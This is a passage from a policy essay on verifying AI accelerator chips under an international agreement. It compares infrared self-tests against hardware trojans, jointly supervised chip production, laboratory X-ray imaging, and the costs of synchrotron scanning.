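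This is a clever way to make a small trojan visible, but it relies on a rough calculation that Huang did not test on a trojan. A state could also spread the extra circuitry across the chip, and Huang concedes that designers may need further measures to force it into one place. Both states would have to trust the self-test, so they would want to design it together or in public.

The main advantage of infrared is that each state can bring its own camera and inspect a chip already mounted on its circuit board. As Huang points out, this avoids the risk of tampering on the way to and from a synchrotron. But the camera needs a clear view of the chip's back, which a tamper-proof enclosure would block. Inspectors would have to take the picture first, then guard the chip until the enclosure is sealed.

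### Watching the factory instead

The two states could also watch the chip being made. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking some of the manufacturing machines so that they can produce only the agreed design. An international representative would have to approve any change. One observer from each bloc would be on site at all times, and the staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. The states would also invite intelligence agencies to try to sabotage the process and reward any that succeeded.

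To get a bad batch through, an attacker would have to alter several machines without the observers noticing, corrupt the random assignment of chips to test sites, compromise the right site and avoid the final sampling. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. That is plausible, but it is their judgement about a system that doesn't exist yet.

Joint supervision can also make up for two weaknesses of X-ray imaging. If observers can check the machine settings that control doping, they might catch a change that an X-ray scan would miss. If the two states design the chip together, each can ask the other to justify every choice. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and an image of the chip would not expose that kind of weakness.

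The main objection is that observers who spend months in the factory, with enough access to notice sabotage, might learn trade secrets that an X-ray scan doesn't reveal, such as manufacturing steps. Harack and colleagues therefore expect strong resistance unless somebody finds a way to supervise production without exposing such secrets. For many leading accelerators, Chinese observers would probably have to work inside a Taiwanese factory, which Taiwan and the United States would be very unlikely to accept.

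An open verification chip made at an older factory is a more realistic case, because there is less to hide. The states could set up a production line for that one chip, so the observers would never see the factory's other products.

Both states would still have to trust the observers and the locks and software on the machines. Supervision also would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use. Harack and colleagues expect joint design and production to take much more work than using existing hardware, so a state that wanted an agreement quickly would need another method in the meantime.

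If the blocs can't work together in one factory, they could fall back on Aarne and Petrie's device with a security processor from each bloc. Both blocs would then have to trust the part that compares the processors, as well as the enclosure around it. The enclosure could have several layers, each made by a different bloc. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device if it believed the blocs would not conspire.

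### An X-ray instrument in each state's laboratory

A state could avoid foreign synchrotrons by building a small X-ray instrument. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2022) describes one about 1.7 metres long, 1.3 metres wide and 2 metres tall. It fires a narrow beam of electrons at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip. The platinum gives off X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide, and these pass through the wiring to a detector. The instrument imaged a six-layer sample with 160-nanometre features, taken from a chip made with a 130-nanometre process, which dates from the early 2000s.

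The instrument was slow because its detector had only 240 pixels and caught few X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* reports that researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology fitted a commercial detector with more than four million pixels. They then imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of the same chip in just over 10 hours, compared with more than 200 hours for the earlier scan. They also found that less than two hours of the new data would have given a similar image.

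The resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres is still far coarser than the synchrotron record. The smallest volume the laboratory method can resolve is about 7,000 times that of the synchrotron. The researchers expect their next experiment to double the resolution, but the wires in a leading AI chip would still be too fine to resolve. They accept that synchrotrons will always be faster and sharper.

The synchrotron's advantage in speed may be smaller than its advantage in resolution. The laboratory scan produced about 9.4 million voxels, or a little under a million an hour. If two hours of data are enough, the rate rises to nearly five million an hour. The Argonne scan, made before the facility upgraded its ring, produced about 34 million an hour, counting only the detail that the measurements supported without a neural network. On these figures, the synchrotron was roughly 7 to 40 times faster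 and recorded finer detail.

A square millimetre of the six-layer chip would take more than three years at the ten-hour rate and about seven and a half months at the two-hour rate. At the faster rate, ten instruments working on matching pieces could finish in a little over three weeks. A government could plausibly afford ten such instruments but could not easily build ten synchrotrons.

Preparing the sample would still leave the chip unusable. The researchers thinned their chip until only six layers of wiring remained, ground the silicon down to 8.6 micrometres and added platinum. They could tilt it only part of the way round, so they expected details to be about 1.6 times less sharp in depth than sideways.

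Owning the instrument also doesn't make a state fully independent. The new detector is a DECTRIS Eiger2, from the same family as the detectors used in the main synchrotron chip scans. A state worried about hidden faults in that family would need to examine the detector or make another. The original 240-pixel detector shows that a different technology can work, but much more slowly.

The larger difficulty is political, because the inspected state would have to hand over a chip and might reject the result. If each state had an instrument, they could exchange specimens and compare images, but this would bring back the problems of custody and secrecy. This option would therefore work best for an open chip from an older generation, where a state mainly wants to make sure the chip is safe.

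### When would a few scans still be worthwhile?

Supporters of imaging can reply that none of these alternatives shows inspectors all the wiring inside the chip they depend on. A self-test relies on the chip's own circuits, and a factory log relies on the factory's machines. An X-ray scan uses different equipment, so anyone who fooled the factory observers would also have to fool the X-ray facility. Aarne and Petrie themselves combine supervised production with imaging of a small sample.

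The argument is strongest for a small number of chips on which the whole agreement depends. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators in groups of 300, Cankaya's perimeter would monitor about 330 groups. The third party's computers in the sealed room would also be candidates for scanning, since neither rival makes them. Their powerful processors would be impractical to scan completely, but their small trusted chips might be simple enough.

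The designers should also put the critical circuit in one small, known place, so that a fine scan of it takes hours instead of weeks. The rest of the chip would still need to be checked by quicker methods, because a trojan elsewhere might interfere with the critical circuit.

A scan is worth paying for only if it could find the kind of trojan the states are worried about. To find it, they would need a public design to compare with the image, and a self-test like Huang's that forces a trojan to be large enough to see. If one bad chip could defeat the agreement, they would also need cut-and-choose or two processors from different blocs.

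In Aarne and Petrie's example, the second processor might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost. For a million accelerators at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the extra 5 per cent would come to $1.5 billion. If scans of a simple shared processor gave both states enough confidence to leave out the second one, a dedicated beamline costing tens of millions of euros could save many times its cost. But if each state can make its own trusted chips and the perimeter works, there is little reason to build the beamline.
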